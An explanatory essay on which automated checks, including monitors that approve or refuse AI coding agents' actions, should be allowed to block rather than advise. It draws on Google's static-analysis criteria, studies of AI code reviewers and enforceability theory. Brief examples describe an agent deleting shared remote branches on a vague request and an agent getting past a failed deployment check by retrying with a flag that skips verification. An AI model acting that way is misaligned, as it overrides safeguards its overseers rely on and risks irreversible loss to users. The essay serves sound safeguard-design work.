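# When an automated system may block an action on safety grounds

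## What it means for an automated system to block an action

An automated safety check evaluates an action before a person or machine takes it. Many checks only report the result to someone, but others can block the action. For example, a software company's build system may reject code that fails a test, a video site may reject an upload that matches known abuse material, and the flight computers of some airliners will not carry out a command that would stall the aircraft. AI agents, programs in which a language model runs commands and operates other software for a user, are now subject to both kinds of check. Designers must decide which checks may block an action and which may only report a result.

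### One command, five responses

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model approves or refuses a coding agent's actions. In one example, a user tells the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Local branches exist only on the user's own machine, and remote branches are on the server the whole team shares. The agent lists the remote branches, builds a pattern to match the old ones, and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic would block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

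Suppose a check examines the command before it runs and returns the verdict "suspect". The system around the check can respond in several ways.

The system can log the verdict and do nothing else. Logging doesn't prevent the action, so the branches are still deleted immediately, but a colleague may be able to restore the work if the record includes the identifier of each branch's last commit.

A warning, unlike a log entry, reaches someone at the time of the action, but the deletion still runs. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a design for the software that surrounds an agent, uses "warn" in this sense, for a suspicious action that the system allows and logs. The warning can also go to the agent instead of a person. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a response called reflection, in which the agent receives the feedback and can correct its course. A warning that arrives together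 with the result of a deletion is too late to save the branches.

Asking holds the command until a person answers. The user sees the list of remote branches and says yes or no, which in this case would probably settle the matter. But Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of prompts, and that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. The figure alone does not prove inattention, since most of the commands may well have been harmless, but a prompt protects only as far as someone reads it. It also needs someone to be there. When *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) ran agents without a human present, "ask" and "block" both stopped the action.

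A delay also holds the command, but it can end without anyone's permission. The server might keep the deletion waiting for a day, notify the people who wrote the branches, and carry it out unless one of them objects. Under a prompt, the action would stay blocked if nobody responded. The delay in *RATION* (2026), an access-control system for agents, is shorter. When a tool call would push the agent past a threshold of normal activity, the monitor holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises the threshold by half so that it does not keep interrupting at the same level of activity. *ElephantBroker* has a variant in which the agent must first supply evidence. This would suit the branches well, since the evidence could be proof that every commit on them already exists in the main line of the code.

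Blocking an action means that the command does not run, and that waiting will not change this. *RATION* reserves blocking for calls that break an explicit rule. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for enforcing procedures on agents, defines three responses of differing strictness. A hard stop refuses the call and ends the whole run. A soft block refuses the call but returns an error so that the agent can try something else. "Block and warn" refuses the call once but executes it if the agent's very next call is identical, on the theory that the repetition is deliberate. This last response is barely a block, since the agent whose judgment is in doubt can override it by repeating the call.

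A system can also reshape an action, which is a response that doesn't fit on this scale. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) includes reshaping among the things a control may do at run time. For example, a system might rewrite the command so that it deletes only local branches. The system then runs an action the agent did not propose, which raises separate problems.

### Check, gate, block and override

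A *check* is a procedure that examines a proposed action and returns a verdict. A *gate* is a check placed so that the action cannot proceed unless the verdict allows it. For example, a script that looks for deletions of remote branches is a gate if the server runs it before accepting each command. If someone runs the same script every night over the previous day's logs, it is only a check. A gate *blocks* an action when it stops the action from proceeding, rather than issuing a warning or requesting approval. In medicine, this is called a hard stop. An *advisory finding* is a verdict that its recipient is free to ignore.

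An automated reviewer can produce both blocking and non-blocking findings. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a study of coding agents that write specifications and plans before they write code, counted 508 findings by an automated reviewer, of which 75 were blocking. The workflow requires a fix for each blocking finding and passes the rest to the user.

An *override* is a defined way for an authorised person to let a blocked action proceed. It can be narrow. Under Anthropic's configuration guide for its coding agent, a user can lift the ordinary block on force-pushing, which overwrites the history on the server, by writing "force-push this branch" but not by writing "clean up the repo", which doesn't mention the dangerous act. Some other rules apply whatever the user writes. An override differs from a workaround, which gets past a block that no authorised person has lifted. In another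 of Anthropic's examples, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent worked around it by trying again with a flag that skips verification.

### The verdict and the decision

Kachuee and colleagues separate two steps that are easily confused, what a check concludes and what the system does next. Each of their safeguards returns only whether an event violates a policy and why. A separately configured table maps each violation to one of four decisions: allow, reflect, confirm with the user, or block. If safeguards disagree, the most restrictive decision applies. An operator can therefore switch a noisy safeguard from blocking to reflection without changing the safeguard itself.

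Hu and colleagues go further with a system that diagnoses whether material is unsafe, but leaves the decision on whether the agent may act to a separate gate that never reads the diagnosis. They separate the two because a correct diagnosis can lead to a wrong block. For example, a security analyst might ask an agent to save a phishing email for an authorised investigation. The email is harmful, but the agent should still save it.

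In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) measured how much the decision rule matters when the verdict is held fixed. A language model proposed one of seven options. The choice had to respect a protected constraint first and then serve everyone's welfare as well as possible. A reviewer running on the same model examined the proposal and recommended an option. Ali then applied two rules to the same recommendation. Under broad authority, any recommendation the software could read replaced the proposal. The narrower rule also required the reviewer to fill in a record, which a program compared with the task data, showing that the proposal broke the constraint and that the replacement did not.

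On 96 tasks where the original proposal was already correct, broad authority turned 85 right answers into wrong ones with each of the two models that Ali tried. The narrower rule turned none wrong. In a second set of tasks, however, many proposals respected the constraints without being the best available, and the reviewer could often improve them. The narrower rule forbade this, and the share of best answers among such proposals fell by 51.0 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other. As Ali points out, the direction of both effects follows from the rules; the experiment reveals only their size, for two fairly small models on synthetic problems. The reviewer also had the power to replace a decision, which is more than the power to stop one. Still, the reviews were word for word the same under both rules and the outcomes were far apart, so knowing whether a check is good is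 not enough to decide what authority to give it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A gate can err in two directions. A *false block* is a block on an action that the gate should have allowed. A *miss* is a harmful action that it lets through. Suppose that a gate examines 1,040 commands from a coding agent, and that people later establish which of them were harmful. The counts are invented:

| | Harmful commands | Harmless commands |
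|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks | 30 | 20 (false blocks) |
| Gate lets through | 10 (misses) | 980 |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that a check flags or blocks, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged or blocked actions that are harmful, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of harmful actions that get through, here 10 out of 40, or 25%.

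The first two figures count the same 20 mistakes against different totals. An engineer can truthfully report that the gate handles 98% of harmless commands correctly, while the people whose commands it stops will find that two blocks in five are wrong. Anyone who sets a limit on errors therefore has to say which total they are counted against, and people often do not. In *AI as a CI/CD Gate*, a practitioner's essay on code review, Pan (2026) would let an AI reviewer block only where its false-positive rate is under 5%, but does not define the rate. The gate in the table passes at 2% if the rate is the share of harmless actions that are blocked, but fails at 40% if it is the share of blocks that are mistaken.

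The table also assumes that someone knows which commands were harmful, which is often hard to determine. Hu and colleagues' gate declined 25 proposed actions during legitimate tasks, but they would not call these refusals false positives, because an agent can propose a mistaken action during such a task. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* likewise does not report how many of its 508 findings were real defects. In the example of the old branches, a block is a false positive if the user did mean the remote ones, but neither the command nor the repository shows whether they did.

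### Three conditions for the power to block

A check that only advises can afford a good many mistakes, since its readers can ignore it. A gate takes that freedom away, and so it seems reasonable to ask more of it. One proposal is that a check should have the power to block only if it meets three conditions:

1. Facts available before the action settle whether the check's criterion applies, without interpretation.
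2. It costs little to run the check and little to confirm that a given verdict is right.
3. Someone has measured the check's error rates on actions like those it will govern, and they are low.

Work on related problems offers some support for each. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), on verifying agents' actions before they take effect, divides its checks into exact ones, where a failure means that the action is definitely wrong, and comparisons against an imperfect reference. All of its false positives come from the comparisons. OpenAI says it tuned its code-review agent so that the expected benefit of a finding should exceed the expected effort of verifying it and the damage from a false alarm. OpenAI was deciding whether to show a finding, but this balance matters more for a block, because the person affected cannot choose to ignore it. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026)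 makes it a design rule to separate a model's predictive confidence from its authority to act automatically, and to base that authority on representative audits as well as the score.

This doesn't prove that the three conditions are the right ones, and others have proposed different lists. Koch would enforce a rule at run time when the system can observe the relevant event beforehand, the rule is determinate, the intervention is tolerable in practice, and a later review would come too late. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI systems build, defend and test, makes the need for human involvement depend on an action's consequence, reversibility and urgency, whether anyone can verify it, and whether an adversary is involved. Pan wants a low false-positive rate, an unambiguous severity and an obvious fix. Determinacy, verifiability and error rates each appear in at least one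 of these lists. But every list also includes the harm at stake or whether anyone can still repair it, which the three conditions leave out.

So the three conditions are a proposal, to be tested by asking whether each is necessary and whether together they are sufficient. A condition is unnecessary if a check that lacks it should block all the same. The check that stops the deletion of the old branches may be one. Few people would want that deletion to run, yet the reasons for stopping it include the vagueness of the request and a guess at what the user meant, neither of which a fixed procedure can determine from the command. The three conditions are insufficient if a check that meets them all should still only advise. A rule that no commit message may exceed 72 characters is exact, takes no effort to confirm and almost never misfires, but it is far from obvious that it should be able to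 delay an urgent security fix.

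## The model case: what may stop a software build and what may only comment

Google runs hundreds of automated checks on its programmers' code and has had to decide which of them may stop the work. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) gives the company's criteria. A static analysis tool looks for likely mistakes in source code without running it, and programmers see its findings in two main places. One is the compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. A compiler error stops the build, so a check in the compiler is a gate. The other is code review, where a colleague reads a proposed change before it joins the shared code. A check at this stage is advisory and posts its findings as comments next to the relevant lines.

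| | Compiler error | Code-review comment |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Easy to understand | Easy for any engineer to understand |
| Fix | Easy, and mechanical where possible | Clear, but may take more time or thought |
| Effective false positives | None | Under 10% |
| Subject | Correctness only | Anything that could significantly affect the quality of the code |

Two well-known bugs illustrate the difference. A mistake in formatting dates once caused a large outage at Twitter, and at Google code containing that mistake would not compile. Another bug, known as "goto fail", made a widely used security library accept invalid certificates. Google's check for braces after every "if" would have caught it, but that is a style rule, so under these criteria it belongs in code review, however serious the bugs it sometimes catches. Sadowski and colleagues keep such rules out of the compiler because programmers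 also compile code they are still working on. A check for unreachable code, for example, would get in the way of someone who had briefly disabled a few lines to find a bug.

A compiler should not stop a build over style, but some later checks may block a change for that reason. Google's book on software engineering describes one, the presubmit check, which can refuse a change when its author tries to add it to the shared code. Google offers this because programmers can ignore comments in code review. Presubmit checks confirm, among other things, that the code is well formatted and that the message describing the change does not contain the words "DO NOT SUBMIT". Blocking over style is easier to justify at this stage because the author considers the work finished and a formatting program can correct the layout automatically. A 72-character limit on commit messages might reasonably block a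 change here, though a compiler should not enforce one.

### Effective false positives

Google counts a finding as an *effective false positive* if the developer who saw it took no positive action, whereas a tool's author counts a report as a false positive if it is factually wrong. Under Google's definition, a mistaken report does not count if it prompts a worthwhile change. For example, one check flags code that searches a table's values, in case the programmer meant to search its keys. Some programmers did mean the values, but the warning still leads them to use a more clearly named operation. A correct report can also be an effective false positive, if the developer does not understand it and does nothing. The team behind Google's Java checks used to receive a complaint about once a week that one check had miscounted the arguments to a formatting function. The check was right every time,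 and the complaints stopped when the team reworded the message.

The rate is a share of the findings that developers see, so a ceiling of 10% means a precision of at least 90%, as developers judge it. The ceiling does not limit the share of sound code that a check may flag.

This definition is hard to apply to a check that can block a build. A programmer whose code will not compile has to change something whether or not the check was right, so a false block would look like a success. Google explains the compiler criterion more plainly, saying that a check should never stop the build for correct code. Evidence that a check meets this standard has to come from before it could block. *Tricorder*, a 2015 paper by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues on the system behind Google's review comments, describes one way to get that evidence, which is to run a new check over existing code and examine a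 statistically sound sample of its findings by hand.

The 10% cut-off has no formal derivation. In a footnote to the 2018 article, Sadowski and colleagues admit that the first author chose it "somewhat arbitrarily", though they add that it seems to suit developers and matches the cut-off at other companies. They report that 10% worked, but give no reason to think that 5% or 15% would have failed.

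Once a check is running in code review, Google estimates its rate from clicks. Reviewers can click "Please fix", authors can click "Apply fix", and either can click "Not useful". If "Not useful" makes up 10% or more of these clicks, the check goes on probation, and above 25% Google may switch it off immediately. Across all checks, the share was about 5% in late 2014. However, some developers fix a problem or ignore a finding without clicking anything, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The Tricorder paper acknowledges this and treats the clicks as a signal of annoyance.

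### What Google learned from FindBugs

The criteria followed a series of failures with FindBugs, an outside tool that looks for error patterns in Java programs. From 2006, Google ran it every night on all its code and put the results on a dashboard. It found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard because it was outside their usual routine and did not clearly separate new findings from old ones.

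A small team then began to sort the new findings by hand and file bug reports for the most important. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings. They fixed 640, or 16% of those they reviewed. They also filed bug reports for 1,746, so they evidently believed many of the warnings, but a good share of the bugs were not important enough to fix. The effective false-positive rate for that week was 84% if only a fix counts as positive action. If a bug report counts too, it was between 40% and 56%, depending on how many of the fixed bugs also had a report.

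In the third attempt, FindBugs posted its warnings as comments in code review. Developers could set their own filters for the comments, so colleagues on the same project saw different results. Effective false positives also made developers lose confidence in the tool. Google dropped the integration when it replaced its review software in 2011. By 2014 only 35 developers were running FindBugs themselves, and 20 of them ran it just once.

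The team that maintains Google's C++ compiler found that programmers ignored its warnings, which appear during a build but do not stop it. So the team made its new checks produce errors, which do stop the build. Google now avoids compiler warnings altogether for Java and C++. A check either stops the build or its results appear elsewhere, usually in code review.

A new error would also break any existing code that contains the mistake, so before turning one on, the team runs the check over the whole codebase, refines it, and fixes every existing instance. The Java team did this for a check that catches two arguments passed in the wrong order, and sent the engineers responsible for each project a patch to approve. When Google surveyed developers who had received such patches, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral, and 2% responded negatively.

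The clean-up probably does as much to make a check accurate as to keep existing builds working. A team that has run its check on billions of lines of code, and had the code's owners review each fix, will have seen most of the check's mistakes before it can stop a build. But the need for a clean-up also keeps some checks for serious problems from blocking builds, because those problems have no automatic fix and nobody could repair every instance by hand at Google's scale. Those checks remain in code review, where they can at least discourage new instances.

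### Why a block needs better evidence than advice

The reasoning behind the two sets of criteria can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. A block costs the person it stops their time and holds up their work, even when the check is wrong.
2. That person cannot discount a block, as they could discount a comment.
3. People who meet repeated false blocks find ways round the gate, and it then stops catching real problems too.

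If these are true, a check needs better evidence behind it to block than to advise.

How much a block disrupts work varies a great deal. Google's compilers apply the same settings to everyone, so one bad check would stop every programmer who wrote the pattern it flags. But a programmer who can apply a suggested fix in a few seconds loses very little even when the error is mistaken. This may be the best reason for the criterion that a compiler error be easy to fix.

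Being able to discount a finding matters because developers have information that a check lacks. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers had left on open-source Python projects. They read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to a comment without marking it as resolved. In 112 of them, the developer explained that the code was deliberate. For instance, an AI reviewer pointed out that an alert was slow to disappear, and the developer answered that this was the desired behaviour. In another 67, the comment was wrong. These developers could reply and carry on. If the comments had blocked the build, the developers would have had to change sound code or find someone to let it through.

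Developers do seem to use this freedom. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at one large company. Of those who answered a question about their responses to AI comments, 89% said they had checked whether the comments were valid, and 56% said they had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. But checking takes time and can fail. In *False positive identification rate* (2026), a reader's comment on a Linux news site, iabervon points out that a developer may act on a wrong but convincing finding and so introduce a new bug. Another reader replied that such confident errors were rare in his own use of the tool. Neither gives figures. If iabervon is right, bad advice does more harm than the argument assumes, and the difference between advising and blocking is smaller, though a developer who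 might be persuaded by a wrong comment is still better off than one who has no choice.

The evidence that people bypass a noisy gate is fairly weak. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of its AI code reviewer, asserts that users will bypass a slow, noisy or cumbersome system, but gives no figures. Google's programmers lost confidence in FindBugs, and those who wrote HTML usually hid the results of a style checker that was nearly always unhelpful. Both tools only gave advice, which programmers can ignore without effort. Bypassing a gate is harder, so people may tolerate more errors before they try. Still, a programmer with a deadline has a strong reason to use a flag that skips verification.

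### If nobody follows the advice

One objection to a strict bar for blocking is that it might leave serious bugs to warnings that developers ignore. Even an accurate warning protects no one if it is ignored, and Google's experience with compiler warnings supports this objection.

Google put the advice in code review comments, where authors see it while they are still prepared to change the code and reviewers can see whether they ignored it. Reviewers can also click "Please fix" on a finding, and by January 2018 they were doing so more than 5,000 times a day. They typically withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment. A person therefore decides, one finding at a time, which advice will hold up the change, and a false positive does so only if a reviewer agrees with it.

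The arrangement relies on colleagues having time to read the code, and AI has given them more code to read. Newman and colleagues asked survey respondents how often they reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted. Of those who compared their work with the time before AI-written code, 47% said this now happened more often and 19% said less often. One developer said that many people "just rubber stamp" changes. Where human review has become a formality, there may be no working alternative to letting an automated check block the build.

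Whether a gate with many false positives is better than nothing depends on the harm at stake. Google mostly writes software for its own servers and can replace a faulty version relatively easily, so it can accept missing a bug that a noisier gate would have caught. Sadowski and colleagues note that the tradeoffs of more sophisticated analysis may be very different for aircraft or medical devices. If a missed problem could kill someone, a gate that is wrong fairly often could be better than an accurate comment that nobody reads. The argument therefore supports requiring more evidence for the same check to block than to advise, other things being equal, but it does not establish that every gate must be free of false positives.

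### AI reviewers

Google's checks match patterns that somebody wrote down. An AI reviewer reads a change much as a colleague would and can comment on anything, so nobody can clean up in advance everything it might flag.

Trębacz and colleagues describe how OpenAI dealt with false alarms in such a reviewer. The company preferred precision to recall, the share of real problems that a reviewer finds. It accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for comments that developers would trust. In shortened notation, OpenAI wants the reviewer to produce findings that maximise

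$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the finding is right, $S$ is the loss that a correct finding prevents, and $F$ is the damage from a false alarm. $V$ is the work of checking the finding, which somebody has to do whether the finding is right or wrong.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that catching a certain bug in review saves an hour, checking the finding takes a developer five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. The comment is worth posting if it has more than about a 15% chance of being right. If the same finding blocked the change, and a false alarm therefore wasted two hours instead of the extra five minutes, it would need more than a 69% chance. The formula also explains why OpenAI would suppress some correct findings. A spelling mistake in a code comment in someone's personal notebook does almost no harm, so reporting it may not be worth the time it takes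 to read the report.

OpenAI applies a different standard when it trains models to write code. Automated checks grade the model's attempts, and OpenAI wants them to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they also raise false alarms. No developer has to read those alarms, and the checks can use extra information about the task. The acceptable error rate therefore depends on how the result is used, as it does at Google, but at OpenAI the advice that people read has to be more precise.

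When the reviewer comments on a change at OpenAI, the author changes the code in response 52.7% of the time. The figure is 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent and 53% for those written by people. By Google's definition, the remaining 47.3% are effective false positives, nearly five times the share Google allows for review comments. The comparison is rough, since Google relies on clicks, which leave out findings that people silently ignore. It is also unclear how many of the comments that led to no change were wrong and how many were correct but unimportant. Even so, these figures would not justify letting the reviewer's findings block changes in general, and OpenAI does not propose it. The company calls the reviewer a support tool and warns that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

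These are a vendor's figures for its own product, so independent studies carry more weight. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers resolved 72.9% of comments by GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% of those by Cursor and 54.8% of those by OpenAI's Codex. "Resolved" means that someone marked the discussion as closed, which they can do without changing anything. Developers had also accepted the comment in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions, so the rates can be wrong in both directions. The paper is also inconsistent about the period its data cover. Its most useful result for Google's criteria may be that comments with a ready-made fix were resolved more often, at 75.5% against 64.6% for those without, which fits Google's insistence on findings that are easy to act on.

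Another claim comes from Qodo, a company that sells AI code review, which reported that 80% of changes received no human comment once AI review was on. That may only mean that people stopped looking. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can review code alone, using 3,109 proposed changes from a collection of code written by AI agents. Projects eventually merged into the shared code 45.2% of the 281 changes that only automated tools had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of a similar group that only people had reviewed. The tools did not necessarily cause the lower rate, since they may have been left with changes that nobody wanted.

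Chowdhury and colleagues also examined comments on 98 of the abandoned changes. For 12 of the 13 tools, on average fewer than 60% of the comments raised an important problem. This is poor evidence about accuracy, because the researchers identified important problems largely by keywords, looked only at abandoned changes, and included some conventional security scanners.

On GitHub, a reviewer can approve a change, formally request further work, or only comment, and a project can set its rules so that a formal request blocks the merge. In the same study, only automated tools had reviewed 281 of the changes, and on every one the tools only commented. Projects can also require an automated check to pass before a merge. The study's records would not show this, so it cannot rule out that some AI reviewers could block merges that way.

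Stated policies vary much more. Newman and colleagues cite StrongDM, a software company whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code, and guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating-system project that require human review of every change. The Linux kernel's developers have moved more gradually. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) announced an AI reviewer that examines every patch sent to the kernel's main mailing list and at first published its findings on a website. He also planned to email the reviews, but only to the parts of the project that opted in. Someone replied on the mailing list that even this was premature for the code that manages memory, because the false-positive rate was still too high and the emails might be distracting. That person already consulted the website and objected only to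 reviews being sent without a request.

An AI reviewer could still be reliable enough to block a build over some narrow class of bug, even if its comments as a whole are not. Google judges its checks one at a time, whereas most of the figures for AI reviewers pool comments on security holes with comments on spelling. Before letting an AI reviewer block builds, a team would need to know how often it is right about the specific kind of problem it would block, and none of these studies measured that.

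## Objective decidability: can the criterion be settled from facts?

Many of the checks that Google allows to block a change depend on questions with exact answers. For example, a presubmit check can search a message for the words "DO NOT SUBMIT" without anyone deciding how much the words matter. The proposal that a gate's criterion should be *decidable* generalises from cases like this. A criterion is decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts, without interpretation or weighing of degree. A criterion that needs interpretation is a *judgment criterion*.

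*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026), a study of how to sort the rules that AI agents must follow, contrasts two obligations that a firm might have. A few lines of code can check whether the firm has kept its logs for 24 months by comparing its records with the calendar. But code cannot settle whether a disclosure is adequate, because someone has to decide what the customer needed to know and how plainly the firm should have said it.

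A single rule often combines criteria that facts can settle with criteria that require judgment. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A system can calculate from two timestamps whether the disclosure was on time, but deciding whether a conflict is material requires judgment. Rhodes therefore classifies each condition in a rule, which he calls a predicate, instead of the whole rule.

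### What decidability is not

Decidability is a property of the question, and it is easy to confuse with *determinism*, a property of the program answering it. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Language models can come close to this. When Rhodes repeated his questions months later, three models gave the same answer as before at least 97% of the time. If a model that consistent judged whether disclosures are adequate, its verdicts would hardly vary, but they would still depend on its interpretation of "adequate".

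How hard a question is to answer doesn't determine whether facts can settle it. Counting the words in ten thousand contracts is tedious, but the count is exact. Calling a one-line privacy policy inadequate is a judgment, even though anyone can see that it is inadequate.

*Severity* is also separate from decidability. A program can check exactly whether a commit message exceeds the 72-character limit, but exceeding it has almost no consequences. No fixed procedure can determine whether a message is meant to trick someone out of their savings, even though the answer matters a great deal.

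*Agreement between judges* does not make a criterion decidable either. If ten reviewers call a disclosure inadequate, it probably is, but they may share a mistaken assumption about what customers understand. Two clerks can disagree about a decidable question because one miscounted.

Decidability has a stricter meaning in computability theory, where a question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input. The standard example, whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running, is a precisely stated question. Judgment criteria, by contrast, usually fail because nobody has stated exactly what would satisfy them, and Rhodes uses the word "decidable" only by analogy. If a gate cannot determine whether a script will ever finish, it can check something narrower, such as whether the script finished within ten minutes in a trial run.

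### Facts that exist before the action

A gate must be applied using facts available before the action takes place, so it can't use some criteria that an auditor could settle later. For example, if a rule requires a firm to keep each log for 24 months, nobody knows on the day a log is created whether it will last that long. A gate can refuse any command that deletes a log less than 24 months old. That would prevent most violations, but not the loss of a log when a disk fails.

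The computer scientist Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out how far this limit extends. He considered monitors that follow a program one step at a time and terminate it if its next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*. The term is technical and has nothing to do with how much harm is at stake. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happen, where the bad thing happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can undo it. If $\Gamma$ is the set of acceptable runs, then for every unacceptable run $\sigma$

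$$\exists i \;\; \forall \tau : \;\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

Here $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of the run and $\tau$ is any continuation of those steps. The formula means that every violation has a point before which the monitor could have intervened and after which the run cannot be repaired.

"Send no messages after reading a file" is a safety property. To enforce it, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop the next attempt to send.

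"Every customer who pays eventually receives the service" is not a safety property, and no such monitor can enforce it. Suppose a customer has paid and nothing has arrived. However long the customer waits, the seller's program might still deliver at its next step, so the rule has not yet been broken and the monitor never reaches a point at which it should step in. Stopping the program would ensure that the service never came. A monitor can forbid the program from doing anything else until it has served the customer, but the program could still do nothing at all.

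A deadline does not always solve the problem. Schneider discusses a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. A violation now happens at a definite moment, but the monitor still cannot prevent it, because halting a program does not stop the clock.

The theorem covers only monitors that watch and halt. A compiler examines a whole program before it runs, so the theorem doesn't cover Google's compiler checks. Researchers later proved that a monitor that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

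A monitor that can only halt a program can still enforce a stricter policy in place of the one its designers want. Systems that guard secrets often work this way. Whether a message reveals something about a file depends partly on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and a monitor cannot find that out from a single run. It can instead stop all messages once the program has read any file. Every run that the stricter policy allows also satisfies the original one, but the monitor will stop many harmless messages. Schneider notes that, at the extreme, a policy could forbid every run.

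### Rules and standards

Legislators have long faced a similar choice. They can write a *rule*, which fixes in advance what is forbidden, such as driving above 70 miles an hour. Or they can write a *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and leave a court to decide afterwards whether a driver met it.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of each. Rules typically cost more to create, since someone has to work out their content beforehand, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that judge them later. People are also more likely to comply with a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

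Rules suit automated gates because a gate may apply one criterion thousands of times a day, so even a large effort to write it precisely is small per use. A precise rule also lets someone whose action is blocked find out exactly what to change. The EU's Court of Justice draws a related distinction for online uploads, based on whether a platform would have to make an "independent assessment" of the content.

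A precise rule gives the wrong result in some cases, because its wording never quite matches its purpose. A speed limit of 70 prohibits driving at 75 on an empty road on a clear morning, which endangers nobody, but allows 65 in thick fog. A gate with an exact criterion will likewise block some harmless actions and allow some harmful ones, even if its code has no bugs.

Adding detail to a rule can reduce both kinds of error. For example, a speed limit could be lower in fog. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as separate from whether its content is set before or after people act, so even a very complicated law can still be a rule. But whoever writes the rule has to think of fog in advance.

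### Can a model tell which criteria are decidable?

A team that writes its own checks can decide, as it writes each one, whether code can settle the criterion or a judge is needed. A bank or an insurer has to enforce rules that other people wrote. According to a database that Rhodes cites, US federal regulations contain more than a million binding restrictions, of which thousands may apply to one firm. Having a language model sort these restrictions in the same way would be convenient.

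Rhodes tested whether models can do this. He collected 832 predicates from six sources. Of these, 200 were clear cases from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can verify, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers need a judge. Another 231 came from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers. A further 73 came from the rules of a working AI agent that handles credit, and the remaining 328 were synthetic. Four models from three companies labelled every predicate as decidable or as needing judgment, and Rhodes did not let them hedge.

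He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Every pair of models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the clear cases, but scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on regulatory text.

The models also made different kinds of mistake:

| | Regulatory text: judgment called decidable | Regulatory text: decidable called judgment | Agent rules: judgment called decidable |
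|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |

Treating a criterion that requires judgment as decidable is more dangerous than the reverse. Code then reports compliance that nobody has assessed, and the result looks like any other pass. Sending a simple question to an expensive judge wastes money, but the expense is visible.

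On regulatory text, the models erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o and Opus sent more than half of the decidable predicates to a judge, while Llama and Sonnet were more willing to leave judgments to code. On the agent's rules, all four left more judgments to code, and GPT-4o went from the most cautious of the four to the least. Rhodes thinks the wording explains the change, because agent rules mention database fields and so look like simple lookups even when they are not.

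These errors add up, because a rule works properly only if the model sorts every predicate in it correctly. If a model sorted each predicate correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would sort all ten predicates of a ten-part rule correctly only about 60% of the time.

However, the models were less erratic than the low kappas suggest. GPT-4o classified 41 of the regulatory predicates as decidable, and Llama classified 145, including all but two of GPT-4o's. The two models seem to have ranked the predicates in much the same order but applied different thresholds. Kappa cannot be high when two models differ this much in how many predicates they classify as decidable, and Rhodes acknowledges that most pairs agreed nearly as often as their totals allowed. A firm that needs a threshold still has no way to tell which model's is correct.

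Some models also reversed their answers when Rhodes reworded a predicate neutrally without changing its meaning. Opus did so on 33% of the predicates that the models disagreed on, compared with 5% of those they agreed on. For GPT-4o the figures were 44% and 7%. Sonnet and Llama showed no such gap in this test, although Sonnet did when a model wrote the paraphrases.

To try to reduce the disagreement, Rhodes wrote longer instructions with a step-by-step procedure and eight worked examples. The models then disagreed about 34% of the AI Act predicates, down from 65%. Across all the regulatory text, they now agreed on 71 predicates that they had previously disputed, but the agreed label was right for only 57.7% of them. That was better than the earlier majority vote, which was right for 49.3%, but worse than labelling all 71 as decidable, which would have been right for 74.6%. With different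 but equally correct worked examples, the models agreed on a partly different set of previously disputed predicates and labelled 75.9% of them correctly. On the agent's rules, the share in dispute stayed at 33%.

### Testing the check instead of asking the model

Since no single model was reliable, Rhodes built a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, all four models must call a predicate decidable. On regulatory text, 97.0% of the predicates that passed this stage were decidable, but only about a fifth of the decidable predicates passed. On the agent's rules, where the models made the same mistake, 41 predicates passed and 7 of them needed judgment, so the precision was 82.9%.

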